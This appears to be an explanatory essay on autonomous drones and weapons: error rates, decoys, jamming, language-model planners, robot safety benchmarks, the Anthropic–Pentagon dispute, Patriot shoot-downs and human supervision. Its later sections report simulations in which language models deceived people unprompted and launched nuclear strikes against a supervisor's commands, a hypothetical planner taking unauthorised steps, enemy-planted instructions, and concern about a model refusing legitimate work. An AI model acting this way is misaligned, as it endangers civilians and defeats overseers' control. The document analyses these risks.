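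In the thermal-camera comparison, a measure that the paper abbreviates as FDR rose from 0.030 to 0.760 on one set of recordings when the program had learned from other recordings. Some of the recordings have faulty labels, so the exact figure is uncertain. FDR normally stands for the share of alarms that are false. If it has that meaning here, false alarms rose from about 3% of all alarms to 76%.

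### Decoys, drift and lost links

Unlike the weather, an enemy tries to fool sensors. If the enemy in the invented area put out 20 decoys that matched the profile as often as real armoured vehicles do, they would add 19 false alarms, and 92% of all alarms would be wrong. If a drone strikes a decoy in an empty field, the attacker loses only the drone, but a decoy parked beside a house puts the people inside at risk. The enemy may also disguise military vehicles as civilian ones. If the attacker then widens the profile to include lorries and vans, it will also match civilian lorries and vans.

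Navigation errors can take the drone outside the search area, the one thing that people certainly chose. The area in the invented example is a square with sides of two kilometres. If the drone's estimate of its own position is wrong by 500 metres to the east, a quarter of the ground it searches lies outside the square, and nobody has checked who lives there. Jamming of satellite navigation makes such errors more likely. International Business Times reports that the Russian V2U drone compares its camera picture with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because of jamming. Fresh snow or heavy shelling could make the ground differ from the photographs, so changed conditions could cause errors in navigation as well as in recognition.

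Losing the radio link matters most when a person was supposed to correct the other errors. According to the Hindustan Times, jamming along the front in Ukraine is so heavy that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. Wood and colleagues describe autonomy that takes over when the link is lost as a fail-safe. In their account, it lets the mission continue within limits people set beforehand. If the drone then searches for a target, as in Roman Svitan's account of "Terminator" mode, the jamming may also be disrupting its navigation. Wood and colleagues raise a similar worry about swarms, in which an armed drone may lose contact with the group that coordinates it.

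### One fault in every drone

A false alarm rate of 1% can mean two things. The software might have a 1-in-100 chance of mistaking each object for a target on any pass, or it might mistake the same 1 object in 100 for a target on every pass. A test that shows the software each object once gives the same figure in both cases.

The difference matters when an army sends many drones with identical software. Suppose the invented mission uses two drones and attacks only when both classify an object as a target. If their errors were independent, the false alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.01%, the detection rate would fall to about 90%, and only about 1% of alarms would be wrong. If the errors come from the software, the second drone makes the same mistakes as the first. Two tractors whose shape the software mistakes for a target would still cause two false alarms, whichever drones in the fleet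 were used, until somebody found the fault and changed the code.

Two soldiers can also make the same mistake, for instance after the same bad briefing, but their eyes and experience differ in ways that copies of a program do not. A fault can also be deliberate. The Federation of American Scientists' account of the first version of the American directive, from 2012, quotes a list of causes of failure that includes enemy "infiltration into the industrial supply chain". Someone who tampered with a single software update could change the behaviour of every drone that received it.

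### A correct match can be an unlawful attack

All of the error rates so far measure only whether the software classifies an object correctly, so a test counts as a success if the software classifies an armoured vehicle as one. But applying the rules on surrender, wounds and requisitioned lorries often requires facts that no picture contains. A soldier lying wounded in a field may have the same outline as one lying there to shoot.

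Developers could train software to recognise visible signs of protected status, such as raised hands, a white flag or a red cross on a roof, and this would prevent some unlawful attacks. But Liezenga and colleagues' models performed worst on small objects, and a hand or a flag takes up far less of the picture than the vehicle beside it. A crew that has decided to surrender may also have had no chance to show it. An attack may therefore be unlawful even when the software detects no sign of protected status.

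The training categories can make matters worse. Liezenga and colleagues had to merge tanks, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class so that models trained on civilian images could work with military ones. They did not intend the models for operational use, and note that a human operator would have to judge how threatening a detected vehicle was. An unsupervised drone with the same categories would have nobody to make that judgement. In Zaporizhzhia, according to ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, Ukrainian investigators found that the developers had trained the software on civilian objects, including fuel tanks and petrol stations. If so, the drone could have identified a fuel tank correctly and the attack might still have been unlawful.

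### Would a soldier do better?

In 2005 Gordon Johnson of the US military's Joint Forces Command said of armed robots, "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid." He expected them to do a better job than humans, according to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare*. He had a point, because frightened or exhausted people shoot at the wrong things, and a drone has no crew who might need to fire first to survive. International Business Times reports that developers make a similar claim, that self-targeting drones can identify objects more precisely than a remote pilot can in battlefield conditions. That may well be true when jamming has ruined the pilot's video and the software still has a clear picture.

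Testing whether software identifies targets better than soldiers would require giving both the same footage, with the same few seconds for each object and a realistic mix, such as 2 targets among 200 objects. Researchers would have to measure detection and false alarms together, because a soldier who never fires raises no false alarms. The test would need unfamiliar terrain, bad weather, an opponent who tries to deceive both the soldiers and the software, and scenes in which an object matches the target profile but the law protects it. Researchers would also have to decide which soldiers to use for comparison, since software can more easily outperform a remote pilot with a poor video feed than one with a good feed who can wait and look again.

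*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) shows how part of such a test could work, using everyday image recognition. The researchers distorted pictures in 65 ways, combining different types and strengths of distortion, and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People's accuracy differed significantly from their accuracy on undistorted pictures in 58 conditions, though it was still better than chance in 54. The researchers then scored each condition by how far it shifted human performance, which gives a difficulty scale for comparing machines with people. Each condition had only four participants, and they were not soldiers looking for targets.

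The military tests lack that kind of comparison. The experiments by Liu, Liezenga, van Woerden and their colleagues compare models with other models, so we cannot tell from a score of 19.5% in unfamiliar terrain whether a soldier would have got 15% or 90%. Figures from real combat would not easily provide the comparison, because people hide mistakes. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. The entry suggests that machines might be more transparent, but a drone that explodes on impact without a data link may leave no record either.

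Machines plausibly beat people at narrow tasks such as a warship's missile defence. This is unproven for drones that search for vehicles or people with a camera, and the drop in accuracy when conditions change is a good reason not to assume it.

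## What changes when a general AI model plans the mission?

So far the drone's software has only had to decide whether each object matches the target profile. People settled the rest before launch, including the search pattern and the conditions for an attack. A general AI model, which developers train on huge amounts of text and images to handle many kinds of task, can take over much of that work too. The operator of the invented drone could then give an order in ordinary words, such as "find the armoured vehicles that threaten the village and stop them", and the model would work out the steps.

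### From an order in words to movements

Engineers can use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, as the planner. They give it the order, a description of the scene and a list of functions it may call, such as flying to a point, photographing an object or attacking it. The model produces text that names the next function. Ordinary software runs that function, with an autopilot still doing the flying, and adds the result to the text. The model then produces the next step from this longer text.

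A vision-language-action model maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements, according to *HazardArena* (2026), a safety test for such models. It does not write a plan first. Developers train these models mainly to imitate recorded movements, so the models learn which movements usually follow which pictures and words. Engineers can also have a language model break the order into short instructions and a vision-language-action model carry out each one.

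When the target profile is fixed, engineers can test the classifier on ten thousand pictures and count its mistakes, because the definition of a target does not change. When the order is to stop vehicles "that threaten the village", the model determines during the flight what counts as a threat, and may do so differently for the next vehicle. Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, so the same order over the same ground can lead to different plans. Developers can turn the randomness off, but a slightly different camera angle or a rephrased order may still change the plan.

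The operator's decision at activation therefore has to cover every sequence of steps the model could put together from its list of functions, as well as every object in the area. A bad plan wastes battery if the list stops at photographing, but it can end in a strike if the list includes attacking. Under the American directive, the weapon stays semi-autonomous as long as a person selects the targets, however much of the route a model plans.

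A general model is attractive because it can use information that no target profile contains. A profile for armoured vehicles matches a troop carrier even when its crew is standing beside it with raised hands. A general model could in principle take account of the raised hands, an instruction to spare anyone who surrenders, and a message that the unit has accepted a ceasefire.

### New ways to fail

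A model that acts on verbal instructions can misinterpret them. An operator who orders the drone to "clear the road before the convoy arrives" may want it to check the road and report back, while the model plans to destroy whatever is there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar worry about surveillance. It believed that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

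Language models also make unsupported statements, because their training rewards plausible text. A user can check such a statement in a chat, but in the planning cycle it becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next step. If the model describes a blurred shape as a man with a rocket launcher, later steps and the drone's report to its commander may be based on that description. A classifier can also be wrong about the shape, but it produces only a category and a score, not a description of what the shape was doing.

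A general model may also take steps that nobody authorised. Suppose the invented drone has two minutes left and has not found the vehicles it was ordered to stop. A fixed program would run out of time, but a general model might search outside the square or attack a lorry it had earlier rejected. A run-time monitor, a simple program that overrides the main controller at a stated limit, could keep the drone inside the square because position is easy to check, but it could not check whether the lorry was a threat.

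An enemy may also plant instructions in the surroundings that the model treats as its operator's orders.

The US Department of Defense does not dispute that language models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, or that such risks grow when a model acts with little or no human supervision. The court lists both points among the facts that neither side disputed.

### Tests of models that control robots

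*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which measures whether a model recognises that an action is dangerous because of what the objects and people in the scene are. Some of its questions were generated from injuries that hospitals had reported. A model's alignment score is how often it gives the right judgement. Random answers scored 49.2%.

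They also gave the models written rules, called a constitution. With Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.6% on the injury questions and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.0%. With a set of rules by Anthropic, Gemini scored 90.9%. The change of rules raised Gemini's score by about three points, not much less than the four-point gap between the two models under Asimov's laws. Across all parts of the benchmark, Gemini scored 83.6% without a constitution.

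Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a score of 90% means one wrong answer in ten. If a planner misjudged a tenth of the 198 objects that the invented drone must leave alone, it would wrongly clear about 20 for attack, compared with about 2 for the classifier with a 1% false alarm rate. This comparison is rough, because needless caution lowers the alignment score as well as missed danger.

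The content of the questions is a bigger obstacle. The first of the Three Laws forbids a robot to injure a human being, which is reasonable for a kitchen robot, but an armed drone cannot follow it. A weapon's planner would have to judge whom it may attack, which under the law of war depends on things like surrender and military use. Questions about household or workplace injuries do not measure that judgment.

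A model can give a correct answer and still make the wrong movement. *HazardArena* tests the movement, using pairs of scenes that have the same layout and require the same motions, although only one is safe. In an invented example, a robot is told to pour a bottle into a cup, and the bottle contains water in one scene and bleach in the other. A robot that pours both has the skill but ignores the hazard. A robot that spills both lacks the skill, but in a test that used only the bleach, its failure would look like caution.

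*HazardArena* found that models given extra training on only safe examples became better at handling objects but no more careful in unsafe scenes. The paper calls this "hazard amplification", since a more skilful robot can also carry out the dangerous version of a task more often. The researchers tried two remedies: a second model that checks actions while the robot works, and extra training that includes examples of refusing. If the finding holds for weapons, a manufacturer that trains a model only on successful strikes should expect it to hit targets more often without becoming more restrained.

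Other groups have built similar tests, such as *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which concerns the gap between completing a task and doing it safely. These tests help identify kinds of failure, but *HazardArena* measures how robots handle objects, whereas an armed drone searches a wide area while an enemy tries to mislead it. Scores from such tests cannot substitute for a drone's rate of unintended engagements.

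### What software agents can show about a machine

The results most relevant to unauthorised steps come from simulations without a robot. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models play military or foreign policy decision-makers in a simulated world, with options that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five escalated in the early stages. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear actions. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since replaced. They reported that the models deceived people without being told to and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and that better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

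If engineers used one of these models to plan a drone's missions, the same kind of disobedience could occur. The simulations are good evidence that this failure is possible, but much weaker evidence of how often it would happen on a drone. The researchers told the models what role to play and gave them nuclear strikes as an option, whereas a drone's planner has a short list of functions. The models also received a written description of the situation, while a drone has to work it out from poor images, which adds errors that the simulations leave out.

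The largest models run in data centres, so a drone can use only a model that fits on its own computer when an enemy jams its radio link. A buyer can learn little about that smaller model from a test of a large one, whether the result was good or bad.

Good results on software tasks are an especially poor guide to how an agent will perform on a strike mission. A software agent often succeeds by trying again. When its code fails, it uses the error message to rewrite the code. Nobody can undo a strike, and a drone with one warhead gets one attempt. An agent that completes nine out of ten software tasks when allowed several attempts at each might do far worse if only the first attempt counted.

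The simulations apply more directly to models at headquarters than to models on drones, because a model that drafts an operation or proposes targets to staff officers works with text, much as the models in the simulations did. A person can review its proposals, but if the review is hasty, the model may in effect choose the targets for many drones at once.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

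Claude already had a role in military planning when its maker, Anthropic, fell out with the Pentagon. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. "Department of War" is a name the Department of Defense now also uses. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

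In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company refused to drop two of its restrictions but gave up most of the others. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all AI vendors, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

Amodei's case against fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He wrote on 26 February that frontier AI systems, the most capable available, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", although such weapons "may prove critical" for national defence. He added that the necessary guardrails did not exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research on reliability. His objection is to current systems, and better ones could remove it.

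His statement gives no test results, and it treats all fully autonomous weapons alike, although defending a ship in open water is much easier than searching a town. But Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million and little commercial reason to exaggerate its product's faults, though it also benefits somewhat from a reputation for caution.

The Pentagon responded mostly on the question of who decides. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over the department. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or to compel it to provide its services under the Defense Production Act. President Trump then wrote that the commander-in-chief decides how the military fights. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies,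 makes military decisions, but he refused to supply a product for a use he considered unsafe. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the two sides were arguing over who may rule out a use, not over any particular weapon.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, claimed that Anthropic wanted more than a contract term, saying its leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. An army could hardly accept that during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and found that the company could not see how the Pentagon used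 the models, or alter them or shut them down once they were in place.

The Pentagon also had its own argument about reliability. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that the military would be operating a "black box" controlled by a hostile company. Government lawyers later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. That removes the objection specific to Anthropic, but it also means that changing suppliers would not give the Pentagon a model whose workings it could inspect.

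The remaining fear was that Claude would refuse to work. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the appeals court ruling, mentions evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the Pentagon's concern that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The California court had considered a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve it.

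Anthropic worried that a model would attack when it should not, while the Pentagon worried that it would not act when ordered to. These errors resemble a classifier's false alarms and missed targets, and they may trade off in the same way. Training a model to refuse doubtful attacks will probably make it refuse some lawful ones.

The courts reached different results because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation under a law that covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic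 trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model afterwards. Neither court decided whether a general model is reliable enough to select targets.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not stop the rest of the government from using the model, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

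Liang reports that Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to rewrite Directive 3000.09. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. That would be a much wider ban than the one on lethal autonomous warfare that Anthropic had insisted on in the negotiations. He also said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

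## Can a person supervise the machine well enough to prevent a mistake?

The mistakes of classifiers and language models would matter much less if a person could catch them before the weapon struck. To catch them, a supervisor needs a working link to the machine, enough information to tell a right target from a wrong one, enough time to judge, the authority to stop the attack and the willingness to doubt the machine. Lacking any one of these can make the rest useless. For example, an operator with a sharp video feed and a minute to decide may still let the drone hit a tractor if they have stopped checking its alarms after months of correct ones.

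The drone's default when the operator does nothing also matters. If the operator is distracted, a drone that needs approval before each strike will not hit a tractor it has mistaken for a target, but a drone that strikes unless the operator objects will. The operator is "in the loop" in the first arrangement and "on the loop" in the second.

### A time budget

Suppose the invented drone flies at 30 metres a second and recognises an object from 500 metres away. If it flies straight at the object, it arrives in 16.7 seconds. If eight drones alert one operator at the same moment, the operator has about 2 seconds for each.

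These times are upper limits. If the picture takes half a second to reach the operator and the command takes half a second to return, the operator loses one second. If the drone also needs the last 100 metres to turn away, the operator loses another 3.3 seconds.

| Distance at recognition | Alarms at once | Seconds per alarm | Seconds per alarm after delay and turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 1 | 16.7 | 12.3 |
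| 500 m | 8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 200 m | 1 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 200 m | 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Suppose one operator watches eight drones, each over its own area like the invented one. Together they raise about 31 alarms in 20 minutes, which at 16.7 seconds each would fill less than half of the operator's time. Even if the alarms arrive at random, there is nearly a one-in-three chance that another drone raises an alarm during the 16.7 seconds needed for the first. Overlaps would be more likely if a convoy, a change in the weather or a fault in the shared software set off several drones together, as could happen.

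Engineers can give the operator more time by making the drone circle until the operator decides. Circling uses battery, and the target may move away, but a drone looking for parked vehicles can often wait. A missile defence crew has to act before the incoming missile arrives.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

People can fail to prevent a mistake even when they have a few seconds and the authority to decide. The American Patriot system, which fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles, killed three airmen by mistake in two incidents during the invasion of Iraq.

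In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that worked at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, and the Army at first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an interception, and after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

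#### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF's inquiry, reports that a nearby Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

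The inquiry found that the descending Tornado met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. Narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, would have suited this war better. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A second, unencrypted IFF code might have saved the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace.

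The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two estimates may cover different periods, such as the whole approach and the final decision. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

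This crew had the authority to hold fire and perhaps enough time, but it lacked a good link, good information and the habit of questioning the machine.

#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, but the software stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The software was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

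US Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In its summary, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch. Each unit's report made the others "increasingly confident". Hawley's explanation of the order is probably the better one, because he wrote later and had followed the Army's inquiry from close by, but in both accounts the operators believed in a missile that was not there.

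Central Command's account also shows a weakness in relying on a second opinion. Two batteries can make the same mistake, as can two drones with identical software, so agreement between the batteries may add little assurance that they are right.

The standby order was meant to put a person back in control. It failed because the command to make the launchers ready also caused them to fire, and the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The current version of Directive 3000.09, reproduced with comments in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), requires interfaces to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. A launcher control that met this rule would have shown the officer that the system would fire once the launchers were ready.

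#### What the reviews concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It had engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. But those nine flew among some 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft. The two wrong engagements amounted to about one in 20,000 sorties, yet they were 2 of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%. As in the invented area, wrong engagements made up a large share of the total because real threats were so rare.

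The board blamed poor identification of friend or foe (IFF), weak information sharing between air defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly jets. It recommended giving operators more control. Hawley reports that the Army's own board of inquiry criticised the crews' training as "rote drills" and said the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

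When the Army tested improved software in 2006, friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent". Hawley partly blamed training in which crews completed the scheduled events without becoming competent. By 2017 he was more pessimistic, arguing that people are bad at monitoring a system that is nearly always right, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise complex automation reliably. He had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he has some incentive to see later events as proving him right, but the science board and the Army's inquiry found much the same faults in 2003.

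More human control can also make a defence too slow. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

Friendly fire of this kind still happens. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

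### Why people stop doubting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. A supervisor with this bias may stop looking for contrary evidence, or see it and follow the machine anyway. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Automation bias could lead a supervisor to let a drone strike a tractor it has mistaken for a tank, and algorithm aversion could lead them to call off a strike on a real tank.

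Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how ordinary people respond to advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. They recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds the person then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

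People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice was no better than chance and contradicted the first answer about half the time. Assuming people changed their answer only when contradicted, they gave way in nearly half of those cases. Describing the AI as extensively tested made people only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch, which suggests that they paid little attention to how reliable it was supposed to be.

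People with some familiarity with AI switched most often, in 29% of cases, compared with 19% among the least familiar and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge is riskier than none. This implies that a short army course might make supervisors trust the machine more without teaching them when it fails.

The experiment is weaker evidence about soldiers than its size suggests. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice. The main measure also includes switches to both right and wrong answers, so it shows how much people deferred but not how often deferring led them to a wrong answer. Nobody's life depended on the answers, whereas a Patriot crew that holds fire may die if the missile is real.

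Training does not obviously remove the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias at the US Military Academy with that of the general public. It also cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

In the invented mission, a false alarm rate of 1% means half the alarms are wrong, and the operator soon learns to check them. If engineers cut the rate to 0.1%, only 9% of alarms are wrong, and more than a third of operators would see ten correct alarms in a row. The better software causes far fewer false alarms, but the operator is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

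How much a supervisor helps depends on how alert they are. Suppose an alert operator stops 80% of the 1.98 false alarms and mistakenly stops 10% of the 1.9 correct ones. The share of wrong strikes falls from 51% to about 19%. If a bored operator stops only 20% of the false alarms and none of the correct ones, the share falls only to 45%. An official could truthfully say that both missions had a human on the loop.

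Armies can measure how well operators supervise a system by inserting false alarms into exercises without warning and counting how many the operators catch. Some later training for Patriot crews includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley adds that crews need to stay in the job long enough to become expert, which the Army's usual rotation of personnel prevents.

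### Control when there is no link

If jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer supervise the machine and controls it only through limits set before launch, mainly on area, duration, type of target and number of attacks. Supervised operation also depends partly on choices made in advance. The Tornado was shot down because of broad criteria and missing codes, and both problems existed before anyone in the battery saw the aircraft. The crew had at most a minute to make up for them.

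A smaller search area contains fewer objects that the drone could mistake for a target. Suppose intelligence places both armoured vehicles in one square kilometre that contains 50 of the invented area's 200 objects. The drone would then raise 1.9 correct alarms and about 0.5 false ones, so 20% of alarms would be wrong instead of 51%. If the vehicles have already left, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, compared with 87% in the full area. But navigation errors matter more in a smaller area. A position error of 500 metres to one side would put half of the searched ground outside the intended square, instead of a quarter, unless on-board software detects the error.

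At six seconds per object, the drone can search the smaller area in 5 minutes instead of 20. The shorter time limit gives civilians less time to drive in and soldiers less time to surrender between activation and impact. A commander can also more easily predict what an area will look like in 5 minutes than in 20, particularly if a reconnaissance drone has just filmed it.

Limiting the type of target works only if the sensor can distinguish that type from others. The operator might restrict the profile to tracked vehicles with a gun, which would exclude most tractors. But rain or a badly drawn rectangle can hide the gun, so the drone would also miss more real targets. A broad profile in an area where only military vehicles could be present might do less harm than a narrow one in a village.

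Launching fewer drones is the easiest way to limit the number of attacks. Suppose an army sends ten single-warhead drones after two vehicles, and the drones cannot signal to each other when the vehicles have been destroyed. Any drone that arrives after that can attack only a wreck or the wrong object. Ten launches also give the commander less control than two launches followed by a check of the results.

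Scharre, who led the group that wrote the original Directive 3000.09 in 2012, points out that the 2023 version adds a limit on area, so the department cannot field weapons unbounded in time or space. He also notes that testing must now provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon keeps to such limits, where the old text used the stricter "ensure". The new version also lets operators supervise some defensive weapons remotely without special approval. The old version required people at the site, who could switch off a malfunctioning weapon by hand, which a remote supervisor cannot do if the link is lost.

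### Two standards of human control

Critics of autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control". The phrase is vague, so in 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts about its environment. Under *tracing*, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it who properly understands what it can do and their own responsibility for what it does.

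The invented mission fails the tracking condition if the drone has no link and the area contains farms. Its operator wants to destroy armoured vehicles that are still fighting, and to spare tractors and crews who have surrendered. The drone responds only to shape and heat, so it will attack a surrendered crew's vehicle as readily as any other. With a link and a watchful operator, the drone and operator together can respond to the surrender. They probably cannot if the operator gets eight alarms at once and has 1.5 seconds for each, even though the operator approves every strike. If the area contains only enemy armour, a drone without a link might come close to meeting the condition, but it would still fail if a crew surrendered.

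Tracing depends on what people know. An operator who has heard only that the software is "99% accurate" may not realise that about half the alarms will be wrong, and so does not properly understand what they are launching. Similarly, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" caused a launch without knowing what the order would do. Teaching the hypothetical operator about base rates would help to satisfy the tracing condition, but the drone would hit just as many tractors unless the operator then changed the mission. A commander who fully understood the odds and launched anyway would be easier to hold responsible, but the tractor driver would still be killed.

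The American standard is looser. Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify how much is appropriate. This flexibility makes sense because a rule that a person must approve each shot could get the crew killed during a mass missile attack, but would do little harm for a drone hunting parked vehicles. The invented mission could meet the standard without a link if its commander had studied recent pictures of the area, knew the error rates and had set the time limit accordingly.

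The directive's test could also be too easy to pass, because it requires only that a weapon's design allow judgement, and a rushed commander may not exercise it. American air defences long operated under a similar requirement, "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In practice, he writes, officials considered it met even when it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". For the invented mission, "appropriate" would need figures: how many alarms one operator may handle at once, how many seconds each alarm must get, and what share of planted false alarms the operator must catch before supervising a real attack.

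## Who is answerable when it hits the wrong target?

Suppose the invented drone mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and kills the driver. His family may want a court to punish someone, or they may want money or an explanation of why he died. A state can pay them without anyone going to prison, and an army can explain a mistake that was not a crime. The philosophical dispute is mostly about blame, so the family may still have a claim to compensation or an explanation even if they find nobody to blame.

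### The argument for a responsibility gap

The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. If a candle explodes, its maker is responsible, but someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows candles can start fires.

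Matthias then argues that nobody has this kind of control over a machine that learns while it works. He imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, uses them to judge new ground and drives into a hole. The operator did not tell it to drive there. The programmer chose a sound method, and the data that misled the rover came from Mars. Neural networks are even harder to control, because they contain no readable list of what they have learned and their makers can only test them from outside. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, since simpler ones cannot do the same work, so some harm will occur for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

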